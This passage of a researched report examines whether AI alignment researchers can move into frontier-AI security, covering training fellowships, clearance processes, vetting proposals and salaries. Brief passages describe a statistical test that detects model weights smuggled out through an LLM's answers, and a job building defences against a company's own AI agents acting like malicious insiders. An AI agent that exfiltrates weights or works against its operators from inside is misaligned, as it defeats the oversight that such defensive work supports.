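| Detection, response and insider threat | 1–2 years | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Hardware and cryptography | 3 years or more | 2–3 years | 3 years or more | 1–2 years |
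| Penetration testing | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 1–2 years (3–6 months for AI products) | 2–3 years |
| Security research and development, on a suitable project | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |

The table leaves out corporate security because alignment research barely prepares people for it. In policy and standards, any of the four could probably do useful work after about a year. They would spend much of that year learning the existing standards and how auditors apply them.

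### Training programmes and their results

Few programmes teach security to alignment researchers. AI Security Bootcamp began by doing so but has since changed its audience. Its four-week course in London in August 2025 was for people who knew machine learning but were new to security. The course started with cryptography and networks, moved on to AI chips and software supply chains, and finished with attacks on machine learning. In the last week, participants did a project, such as re-creating a major cyberattack in a controlled environment.

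AI Security Bootcamp's second run, in Singapore in April 2026, offered 10 to 12 places to security professionals with at least five years' hands-on experience, and required no background in AI. The course lasted seven days, with some preparation beforehand, whereas the course for AI researchers had lasted four weeks. That difference fits the asymmetry argument, but it shows only what the organisers thought they could teach in the time. Shulman, one of the people 80,000 Hours thanks, was also the security lead for the Singapore course. The announcement gives no results from London, so it's unclear whether the organisers changed audience because the AI researchers had struggled or for another reason.

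Another course, AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, lasts two to six weeks and requires no security background. Most days start with a real incident, such as the 2013 data breach at the American retailer Target, and students then spend several hours building a control that might have prevented it. The course spends one day on confidential computing for AI chips, which is perhaps enough for a researcher to follow a hardware engineer's explanation but far too little to do the engineer's job. The organisers seem to accept this, since most of the uses they suggest for the training involve assessing security proposals and contributing to discussions of threats.

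Other programmes mainly bring security professionals into AI. Participants in the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* work in small teams for four months, at 8 to 30 hours a week, and aim for a publishable result or a working prototype. Heron doesn't require AI experience, but it does require a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography, which rules out most alignment researchers. They could still ask Heron's career advisers, who specialise in information security, which jobs are within reach.

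The systems security track at MATS lasts ten weeks and has similar requirements. MATS wants "real depth in systems or security work" and prefers but doesn't require machine learning experience. Strong candidates have come from company security teams, chip design and government, among other places.

One MATS mentor, Keri Warr, sets a noticeably different bar. Warr is the technical lead of the infrastructure security team at Anthropic, which is working on SL4 and SL5 protections. According to MATS's *Keri Warr*, the only technical background applicants need is some experience of software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, though Warr would prefer depth in at least two. An alignment researcher who programs very well and has done a little security work would fit that description. A supervised fellowship is easier to enter than a permanent job, but Warr presumably knows better than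 most people what the work requires.

MATS fellows have produced at least some security research. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which came out of the programme in October, concerns the same kind of theft that Rinberg and colleagues studied. Suppose a company tests its model's answers for hidden weights and accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary statistical test, that figure holds only if the company checks once, on a fixed amount of data. If it checks again after every answer, the chance of a false alarm at some point rises far above 1 per cent. An anytime-valid test keeps the overall chance within 1 per cent however often the company checks, so the company can act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

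This work mostly requires knowledge of statistics and language models, which many alignment researchers have. Warr co-wrote the 2025 paper with Rinberg and colleagues, so at least one frontier company's security staff take the problem seriously. But an alignment researcher who publishes a paper on it hasn't successfully switched to security until a security team uses the work.

The programmes' overall results look good, but they don't separate security from other work. MATS has had 446 fellows in four years, and about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. More than 200 people have been through the four-month Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of them published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of past fellows joined the company full-time. Anthropic said in an earlier advert that over 40 per cent received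 a full-time offer. The two figures may reflect much the same result, since not everyone accepts an offer.

USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists AI security as a separate track for the cohort that starts in January 2027, so separate figures may follow. Anthropic's examples of past security projects include AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain programs, and a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. The jailbreak method became a key part of Anthropic's safeguards, but neither project was about protecting model weights from theft. Both fellowships also choose their fellows carefully, and many fellows might have found good jobs without them.

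Coefficient Giving pays for career changes directly. Chaver invites applications from people who think they could contribute to AI security but have no job or project in mind yet. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported the first AI Security Bootcamp. Chaver does not say how many recipients went on to security work, and there seems to be no public count of alignment researchers who have made the move by any of these routes.

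### People who have switched

The best-documented switch from alignment to security is Lisa Thiergart's. In 2023 she was a MATS fellow and helped develop activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. She then became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she founded a team that worked on hardware security and verifying how people use AI. By May 2025 she was writing about SL5, and her group has since begun building prototype data centres.

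Thiergart's move from alignment research to security took about two years and went through a neighbouring field. She now runs the SL5 project, so her career is good evidence that an alignment researcher can lead security work and write standards. It is much weaker evidence about how fast an alignment researcher could learn to secure a cluster.

Other people in the field had mixed backgrounds to begin with. One of Thiergart's colleagues, whom MATS calls only Guy, leads the data-centre project. He had studied the geometry of language models and looked for vulnerabilities in embedded devices, the small computers inside other machines.

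Some people have also moved in the opposite direction. Shulman has spent more than six years in security research, including work on malware and robotics, and now works on AI security at Heron. Anthropic says that some of its successful fellows came from cybersecurity, though it doesn't name them. None of these examples show how often switches succeed, because fellowship websites rarely include biographies of people whose switch failed.

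### The Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy

Better evidence about failure comes from the US government, which tried in 2019 to retrain some of its office staff as security analysts. For its first class, the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy chose 30 people, none of whom worked in IT, from more than 1,500 applicants. Nextgov's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills but may not be headed for cyber jobs* (2019) describes a three-month course that led to two industry certificates, one in security essentials and one in handling incidents. The pass rate was high, and in FCW's *Lessons of the Cyber Reskilling Academy* (2021), Jason Gray, chief information officer at the Department of Education, called it "really amazing" that people from outside IT had done this in three months. But Government Executive (2020) reported that the participants didn't move into new positions as the organisers had planned.

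Most of the difficulty was that the participants were mid-career officials, while the security posts they now qualified for were entry-level. MSPB's *Issues of Merit* (2020), a newsletter from the board that studies the federal personnel system, explains that the government sets pay by the job, so moving would have meant a large pay cut. They also couldn't take a security post at their existing grade, because that generally required a year's experience in the field.

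Government Executive blamed the way the government classifies jobs and found no fault with the training, which may be a little generous to the course. Agencies presumably ask for a year's experience because a certificate doesn't show that someone can do the job, and these graduates never got the chance to show they could.

The CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs, also admitted people who already worked in IT to the second class of the Cyber Reskilling Academy. The 20 participants trained for eight weeks. NIST's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy's second cohort moves on, trainers reflect* reports that not all of them had found government security jobs by the time their trainers looked back on the course.

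Alignment researchers would start from a better position, because they can already program and an AI company can decide what to pay someone who changes jobs. But they too would lose seniority. A researcher who leads an alignment team might have to spend a year or two among the less experienced people in security.

The US government later offered academy graduates temporary postings to gain the experience they lacked. Companies could similarly lend a researcher to the security team for six months before either side commits. Dorothy Aronson, chief information officer at the National Science Foundation, also thought that gradual changes within a line of work might work better than complete retraining. If she is right, a researcher on adversarial attacks who starts testing AI products has better prospects than a theorist who takes up network security.

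Even temporary postings depend on managers' willingness to release staff. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined a scheme that allowed federal security staff to work at another agency for six to twelve months. Of the 634 people who applied, 8 completed a posting. Many weren't eligible, and the scheme lacked support from managers at the applicants' home agencies. Managers of alignment teams may be just as reluctant, particularly if they think the research that would go undone is more important than the security work.

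One academy graduate, Shannon Riley, used her training without changing jobs. She worked in the Department of Education's privacy office, which handled data breaches alongside the security team, and she now understood what that team could investigate. An alignment researcher who returns to their team after a bootcamp could be useful in the same way, for example by noticing that an experiment gives an AI agent far more access than it needs.

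## Security clearances and background vetting

A security clearance is a government's decision that a particular person may see classified information. It differs from being eligible for a clearance and from passing a private employer's background check. A former intelligence officer who now does classified work for a defence contractor holds a clearance. A software engineer who is a US citizen with an uneventful past is probably eligible for one, but doesn't hold one because the government has never vetted them. A Canadian engineer can't normally get a US clearance, but may pass a frontier AI company's own checks and work on its most sensitive systems.

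### How the US process works

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance for themselves. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations, says in its *FAQs* for company security officers that an employer has to start the process, because a particular job requires access to classified information. For a private company, that means work on a classified contract. The company also needs its own government approval to handle classified information, and it can't apply for that by itself either. *Jobs That Sponsor a Security Clearance*, an article on a recruitment blog, says a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company before the company can sponsor its staff. A frontier AI company therefore can't have an engineer cleared just to find out whether the engineer is trustworthy.

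Once sponsored by an employer, the applicant fills in Standard Form 86, which asks for extensive information, including a complete ten-year job history and details of relatives. Investigators then search federal records, including the FBI's, check the applicant's finances and interview colleagues, friends and neighbours, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For a Top Secret clearance, they also check the applicant's spouse or live-in partner.

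Finally, officials decide the case using 13 guidelines, published in a directive by the Security Executive Agent (2017), a role held by the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, crime and the use of computers. Officials weigh the good and the bad about the whole person, so one problem doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Applicants can appeal against a refusal.

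The three levels of clearance are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence programmes add further conditions. For example, according to DCSA's *FAQS* on adjudication, some agencies require a polygraph test and some won't accept people with foreign-born relatives. At every level, holders may see only what they need for their job. A clearance generally lasts only while the holder works for a cleared employer and can expect to need access. A former NSA engineer who takes an ordinary job at an AI company may therefore no longer have an active clearance.

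Only US citizens can get a clearance, although in rare cases the government gives a non-citizen a more limited authorisation. Citizens with ties abroad can get one, but those ties may count against them. Under the directive, officials consider whether relatives, friends, housemates or business interests could give a foreign government a way to pressure the applicant, and which country is involved. A researcher whose parents live in Ottawa would probably have an easier time than one whose parents live in Beijing, even if both were equally loyal to the United States.

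Drug use can be a problem for clearance applicants even if it was legal in their state. In April 2026 the US government moved some medical marijuana products into a less restricted category, but *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that continued marijuana use still disqualifies a clearance holder. Past use matters less if it was infrequent or long ago and the person has since stopped. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the applicant's employer allowed staff without clearances to use marijuana off duty, but the federal guidelines make no such allowance. These rules could affect quite a few people in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and state law allows recreational use.

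### How long a clearance takes

The most useful official figures for someone joining a company are DCSA's average clearance times for contractors' staff. The news and jobs site ClearanceJobs reported these for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). A first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, with 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A first Secret clearance took an average of 197 days.

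The government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) are much lower. The council oversees reform of federal vetting.

| Average time from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors' staff, all cases, April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
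| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |

The government-wide rows cover broader categories: "moderate risk" jobs, which include Secret posts, and "high risk" jobs, which include Top Secret posts. They also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Another reason for the gap, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), is that the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits.

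None of these figures is exact. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another recruitment-blog article, reports that the congressional auditor GAO found that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 per cent. Vetting for jobs inside the intelligence agencies takes longer still. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants to expect 9 to 12 months on average, and warns that an existing clearance may not help.

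About 80 per cent of people going through federal vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. Contractors' staff can also get an interim Secret clearance after some basic checks.

AI may shorten waiting times. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them up to a human. But the decision stage now takes longer than the investigation. Even if AI reduced the investigation time to zero, a contractor's Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days unless the other stages also became faster.

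The UK system is similar but less strict about nationality. Its main levels are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material. As in the US, an employer has to sponsor the applicant. Non-British applicants can in principle get either level, although some posts accept only British citizens. Applicants usually need about five years' UK residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A German alignment researcher who has lived in London for six years might therefore qualify for a Security Check, but six years in San Francisco wouldn't normally make them eligible for any US clearance.

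### Which jobs ask for a clearance

At least two OpenAI security adverts mention a clearance. Applicants for OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* post need an active Top Secret clearance or "willingness and eligibility to obtain one". The lead runs the teams that detect and respond to intruders, and needs at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity, which would exclude almost any alignment researcher, even one who could get a clearance.

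OpenAI's posting for a *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* is stricter about clearances. OpenAI lists an active clearance as the first qualification and doesn't list eligibility for one as an alternative. It might make an exception, since it describes the qualifications as things that would help a candidate "thrive". But the engineer secures OpenAI's systems at public-sector customers' sites, and someone without a clearance probably couldn't enter some of them.

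Anthropic treats a clearance as an advantage but not a requirement for its *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector*, a compliance post that involves getting government approval for the company's systems. It also offers to sponsor visas for this job. The offer may be standard wording in its adverts, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't rule out non-citizens for a post that deals with the US government.

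None of the three core engineering posts requires a clearance: Anthropic's senior post protecting model weights, its Security Labs post and OpenAI's infrastructure security post. These jobs are also closer to protecting the weights from theft than the two public-sector posts. These few adverts suggest that companies want clearances mainly for work with government customers and for senior staff who deal with state attackers, and that most of the engineering is open to people without one.

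Applicants for those engineering posts still face a private background check, in which the employer typically checks identity, past jobs and any criminal record. The law limits how companies can use what they find. For example, OpenAI says in its job adverts that it will consider qualified applicants with arrest or conviction records, as California's fair-chance laws require. A company also can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has been meeting a foreign spy.

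### How the two groups differ

There seem to be no public figures for how many security professionals hold clearances. The closest figure is for contractor employees in all occupations, roughly 984,000 of whom DCSA monitors through continuous vetting. This automated system checks records for new problems after a person has been cleared.

Data on alignment researchers are no better. Nobody appears to have published how many hold clearances or a breakdown by citizenship. AI research in the United States draws heavily on people from other countries, so a substantial share of alignment researchers there probably aren't citizens, but any figure would be a guess. Data on country of birth wouldn't show how many are eligible either, because immigrants who have become US citizens can get clearances.

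Security professionals have a clear advantage if they come from the military, intelligence agencies or defence contractors, but only a small group do. Most of the world's 5.5 million security workers live outside the United States, and many of those inside it work for banks or software firms with no classified contracts. A security engineer from a bank would have to go through the same clearance process as an alignment researcher.

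For an alignment researcher who is a US citizen, waiting for a clearance may not add much to the time needed for retraining. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, and a training-cluster engineer might need six to twelve months to become useful in infrastructure security, so the two could largely overlap. Finding a sponsor is harder, because the company must have a classified contract and a job that requires access. It can't sponsor a trainee just because a clearance might be useful later.

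### What a clearance is worth

The main benefit of a clearance is access to classified information about threats. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group has found a secret flaw in a type of router that an AI company uses. The agency may be able to tell a cleared member of the security team, who can have the routers replaced before an attack. But the cleared person may not be allowed to tell colleagues why the work is urgent. A few cleared people with the authority to act on such warnings may be enough for this purpose.

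People with clearances have often worked in high-security environments. OpenAI's detection lead should have experience with air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and an SL5 data centre would depend on such systems. But a clearance doesn't guarantee relevant experience, and an engineer who spent ten years defending classified networks still knows how to do it after the clearance lapses.

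A clearance is also some evidence that a person is unlikely to turn against an employer, because investigators have looked for debts, deception and foreign pressure. But it is far from a guarantee, since Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013.

### Proposals for stricter vetting

Several proposals would bring vetting at AI companies closer to the government's. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, set out a national programme for AI security in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. He wants DCSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. He also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry, so that agencies can share classified information about threats with them.

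Nevo acknowledges that the screening might require changes to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Operators of nuclear power plants must investigate workers before letting them into protected areas without an escort. The investigation includes an FBI criminal-records check and a psychological assessment, but most plant workers don't need a security clearance. A similar law for AI would let companies learn more about their staff than ordinary employers can, even without a classified contract.

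RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), goes into more detail about what such vetting would mean for staff. An employee can give away an algorithmic insight in a short conversation, so personnel measures matter even more for protecting insights than for protecting weights.

| Level of protection for ideas | Some of the personnel measures it adds |
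| --- | --- |
| 2 | Security training, exit procedures for people who leave, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | Cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays are included because a colleague who takes over someone's work for two weeks may notice what that person has been hiding. The RAND report describes what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given attacker. It doesn't say that every company should adopt all these measures.

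The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders and the foreign spies who recruit them were among the main risks, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the burden on research. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under the rules had little say in the discussion.

The draft SL5 standard tries to match government clearances as closely as a private company can. Thiergart and colleagues would assign every post one of five sensitivity levels, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and the company would check the answers against sources it can lawfully use. At the top two levels, it would also interview the person and their references. The company would rescreen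 people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Obligations would increase with access. From the third level, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would face restrictions on what they can do after they leave. Only someone at the fifth level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two such people would have to be present at all times.

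Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether SL5 needs the government's help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. Their uncertainty seems right, because the attacker they have in mind can invent a convincing past for an agent, and a company can check that past only through lawful private sources.

### Hiring speed and foreign talent

The wait for clearances would make it hard for companies to tighten security quickly. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average. A company that planned to rely on government clearances would have to start clearing people before deciding to move to SL5, and would need classified work to justify the clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise companies that might need the highest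 level to begin planning early. The SL5 draft would allow provisional access with extra controls during private vetting, which eases the problem but leaves a partly vetted person near the weights.

Some good candidates would also refuse to be vetted. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the vetting. An alignment researcher with other offers might do the same, particularly if the job also restricted travel and publication. Researchers build their reputations by publishing and by discussing unfinished work with people at other organisations, so these restrictions would probably burden them more than a security engineer whose work was always confidential.

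The loss of foreign talent could be more serious. A company that required a US clearance for everyone with access to its weights would have to move nearly all non-citizens off that work. This would affect people who stay in alignment as well as those who switch to security. Under the SL5 draft, for example, interpretability experiments would run on systems with direct access to the weights. The draft ties vetting to how much access a job gives to protected models, so the researchers responsible for those experiments might need strict vetting too.

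Companies could avoid a citizenship rule by using private vetting, which RAND's highest level allows because it accepts a check equivalent to a clearance. But the hardest people to vet are those who have spent most of their lives abroad, especially in a country whose government won't cooperate. A screening law on the nuclear model might be the best compromise, since Congress could give companies access to more records without excluding every non-citizen. It would still do little to help them verify twenty years spent in China or Russia, so they would have to decide how much risk to accept to hire a good researcher.

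## Pay in companies, government and nonprofits

Someone who passes the vetting may still turn down a security job that pays too little. A person's pay expectation is the lowest pay they would accept for a particular job. The same engineer might accept $200,000 from a government agency they admire but want $350,000 from a company they have doubts about.

Nobody seems to publish pay expectations for either group, so the best available evidence is advertised salaries. These show what an employer is willing to pay, which can be far more than the successful applicant would have settled for. Someone who accepts a job at $320,000 might have taken $220,000, or might have refused anything less than the full amount. Rejected offers would be better evidence, but employers keep them private.

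Advertised ranges are only a rough guide to what the employer pays. OpenAI advertises its infrastructure security post at $266,000 to $445,000. A listing for the same post on an investor's job board gives $325,000 to $405,000 in San Francisco, Seattle and New York, and 10 per cent less in a second zone. The ranges may differ because of location, or because OpenAI changed the range between listings. Location matters even more in OpenAI's *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026), where the range starts at $293,000 in the same three cities and at $234,400 in the lowest-paid zone.

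### Salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI

Comparing jobs within one company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic offers $405,000 to $485,000 for its senior post protecting model weights and $320,000 to $405,000 for a post securing employees' laptops, phones and accounts (*Security Engineer, Corporate Security*, 2026). It offers alignment researchers $350,000 to $500,000.

The corporate security range ends where the senior range begins, so the two posts may be successive steps on one pay scale. If so, security engineers at Anthropic earn between $320,000 and $485,000, and the range for alignment researchers is slightly higher at both ends. The ranges don't show where most people fall within them, but they give no reason to think that Anthropic hires alignment researchers cheaply.

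OpenAI's security salaries are similar. Its *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) offers a base salary of $293,000 to $405,000 for preparing defences against the company's own AI agents, in case they act like malicious insiders. This work is close to AI control, so the job might be among the security roles that appeal most to alignment researchers.

### What equity adds

Both companies also offer equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. Employees usually receive it in instalments over several years and lose the remainder if they leave early. Suppose an engineer with a salary of $400,000 also gets shares worth $800,000, spread evenly over four years. At that price, the shares add $200,000 a year. If the price halves, they add $100,000 a year, and if it doubles, they add $400,000.

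The adverts don't give the size of the equity grants, so it's unclear whether security engineers get more equity than alignment researchers. Even an employee who knows the size of their grant may struggle to value it. If a company's shares don't trade on a stock market, their price comes from occasional deals with investors, and staff can usually sell only when the company lets them. A share option is worth exercising only if the share price rises above the purchase price fixed in the option.

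People also differ in how much financial risk they can take. Someone with a large mortgage might value the shares at very little, while a colleague who expects AI companies to keep growing might accept a lower salary to get more of them. For these reasons it is safer to compare only salaries, though total pay at frontier companies is usually well above the salary.

### Ordinary security jobs and government

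Half of US information security analysts earned less than $129,180 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. The top tenth earned more than $199,850, and the lowest salary for Anthropic's corporate security post is 60 per cent higher than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the official figures include people with only a few years' experience and Anthropic is hiring senior engineers.

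The US government pays senior cyber specialists well by ordinary standards, but much less than the companies do. The Department of Homeland Security's *Career Tracks* lists typical starting salaries for 2025 of $106,700 to $214,500 for technical specialists with at least five years' experience, and $176,000 to $239,500 for executives. Salaries in Washington are 10 per cent higher, and the department can occasionally pay more to a widely recognised expert.

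Defence intelligence agencies have less freedom to raise pay. DCIPS (2026), the pay chart for their certified civilian cyber operators, adds 65 to 80 per cent to basic pay but caps the total at $197,200, the rate for the fourth level of senior officials in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). An operator reaches the cap partway up the second-highest grade, so promotion to the highest grade brings no further rise. Top-grade staff at the nuclear regulator reach the same cap without any cyber supplement, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The supplement therefore raises pay most for mid-career specialists and does little for the most experienced, whom a frontier company would most like to hire.

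Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, pays unusually well for the public sector. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* role pays £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. Almost half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" on top of a base of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level. If the allowance counted too, the contribution would be about £42,000.

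Other government-backed work in Britain pays much less. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026), a fixed-term job in a unit that studies AI-enabled cyberattacks, offers £45,505 to £51,465.

### Nonprofits and small companies

80,000 Hours thinks that even nonprofits can match the pay of other security jobs. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, offers researchers a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and is open to paying "much higher" for exceptional people (METR, 2026). Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, and the top of this range is in fact slightly above Anthropic's for alignment researchers. But a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, so METR's total package is probably still smaller than Anthropic's.

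METR offers $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* and $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Chief Information Security Officer*. Both ranges reach well above Anthropic's for a senior security engineer.

FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, pays far less than METR. It offers $150,000 to $250,000 for a *Senior Research Engineer* and $100,000 to $190,000 for a *Research Engineer*. This may be partly because FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and adjusts pay for location, whereas METR wants most of its technical staff in Berkeley.

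Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and sells software for monitoring AI agents, comes somewhere in between, and it offers equity. It offers an *AI Security Researcher* $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco or £144,000 to £188,000 in London. It offers an *AI Red Team Engineer* less, at $182,000 to $238,000 or £122,000 to £160,000, though it planned to raise salaries soon.

| Job | Annual pay, excluding equity | Date |
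| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, senior security engineer | $405,000–$485,000 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, corporate security engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI, security researcher | $293,000–$405,000 | May 2026 |
| US information security analysts (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $129,180 (median) | May 2025 |
| DHS, technical specialist | $106,700–$214,500 | 2025 |
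| US defence intelligence, certified cyber operator (DCIPS) | $114,831–$197,200 | January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, security engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | July 2026 |
| METR, researcher | $285,548–$503,116 | March 2026 |
| METR, application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | Undated |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | Undated |
| Apollo Research, security researcher (San Francisco) | $214,000–$280,000 | August 2026 |

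### Four career moves

Salary is unlikely to stop a security engineer at a bank or cloud company from joining a frontier AI company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for security analysts at $130,630 in finance and $138,650 in the information industry. An engineer who earns $200,000 would gain at least $120,000 a year by taking Anthropic's corporate security post. The main exception is probably a senior engineer at a large cloud company with many unvested shares, who would be giving up stock that is easy to sell for equity that may be hard to value.

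A government specialist has even more to gain by joining a frontier AI company. Someone at the $197,200 cap would earn 62 per cent more at the bottom of Anthropic's corporate security range, and over twice as much at the bottom of the senior range. They might lose some pension and job security, but only an extraordinarily generous pension would make up for a gap of $120,000 to $200,000 a year. Specialists who stay in government presumably have reasons other than pay.

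The change in pay for a nonprofit alignment researcher who moves into company security depends mostly on which nonprofit they leave. Even a senior engineer at the top of FAR.AI's range would earn at least $70,000 more in Anthropic's corporate security post. A METR researcher in the middle of METR's range earns about $394,000, and would take a salary cut of more than $70,000 if they had to start near the bottom of the security range. Equity might not make up the difference.

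An alignment researcher who leaves a frontier company for government security work stands to lose the most pay. For example, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* job, which involves testing AI systems for weaknesses and writing guidelines, offered $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026. Someone earning $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's salary range for alignment researchers, would lose at least $227,800 a year, more than half their salary. They would probably also give up any shares they hadn't yet received. US conflict-of-interest rules might require them to sell the shares they already owned or stay out of work that affects their old employer.

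The same move costs less in London, at least for people who don't work at one of the largest companies. An AI red-team engineer earning £140,000 at Apollo could in principle make slightly more at the AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't require a career in security, but a newcomer might well start a couple of levels below the top. At level 5, which pays £105,000 to £115,000, the engineer would take a pay cut of at least £25,000.

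### Whether alignment researchers are cheaper

Some alignment researchers accept modest salaries because they care about the work, but those already at frontier companies can be paid more than security staff. An Anthropic alignment researcher on $425,000, for example, earns more than the maximum for the corporate security post. If Anthropic moved that researcher to the corporate security team without a pay cut, it would be paying a trainee more than an experienced engineer. The researcher would normally keep their equity in an internal move.

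The argument works better for some nonprofit staff. METR's researchers are highly paid by any standard except a frontier company's, while FAR.AI's are paid much less. METR's pay range for application security is about 15 per cent above its range for researchers, and Apollo pays its security researcher about 18 per cent more than its AI red-team engineer. A researcher who took a security job at their old salary would therefore save the employer some money. But METR's security post requires seven years' experience and Apollo's requires five, so part of the extra pay is for experience the researcher wouldn't have.

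A low salary at a nonprofit also doesn't prove that a researcher would accept low pay elsewhere. Researchers may accept less from FAR.AI because they believe in its research, but expect the market rate from a company worth billions. Even if one of them would happily take $240,000, a company that advertises a minimum of $320,000 will probably pay at least that, so it wouldn't save money from the researcher's lower expectations. California law also bars employers from asking applicants about their previous salary, which makes it harder to base an offer on what a nonprofit paid.

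Suppose Anthropic hires a FAR.AI engineer who runs training clusters to join its security staff for $320,000 a year, when an experienced security engineer would have cost $405,000. Anthropic saves $85,000 a year in salary. But suppose the new hire needs nine months to become useful and takes up a quarter of a senior colleague's time until then.

- The lost work is worth about $304,000 (nine months at $405,000 a year).
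- The senior colleague's time is worth about $83,000 (a quarter of nine months at $445,000 a year).
- The total cost is about $387,000, which takes roughly four and a half years to recover at $85,000 a year.

This estimate somewhat understates the case for hiring the newcomer, who would do some useful work in those nine months, while an experienced engineer would also need some time to settle in. On the other hand, the newcomer would probably want a raise once they could do the job, which would reduce or eliminate the saving. The result depends heavily on the training time. If the job took only three months to learn, as testing AI products might, Anthropic would recover the cost in about eighteen months.

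Security engineers at banks and cyber operators in government typically earn less than METR researchers and already know how to do security work. A frontier company that wanted to save money on security staff would do better to hire them than to hire alignment researchers.

Nonprofit researchers' low pay expectations may mainly benefit governments and other nonprofits, which can't afford company salaries, provided those employers have experienced people to train them. A FAR.AI engineer on $170,000 could move to NIST's agent security job with little or no loss of salary, while an Anthropic security engineer would lose at least $120,000.

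## What motivates security professionals and alignment researchers

Besides pay, the main motives for taking or staying in a frontier AI security job are interest in the technical problem, loyalty to an employer or country, and concern that AI could cause a catastrophe. One person can have all of these motives. An engineer might enjoy reverse engineering, have served in the navy and also fear misaligned AI. But the strongest motive affects which jobs a person will take. Someone who mainly likes hard puzzles can find them at a bank, and a person motivated mostly by fear of AI may refuse to work for a company that builds it.

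### Security professionals

Security professionals seem to like their work more than they like their employers. When ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 people in security jobs, 68 per cent were content in their current role, but only a third said their organisation treated security as a critical business function. According to Enterprise Security Tech, 80 per cent of respondents called themselves passionate about their work. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025), the full report, adds that they don't necessarily feel the same about their organisations.

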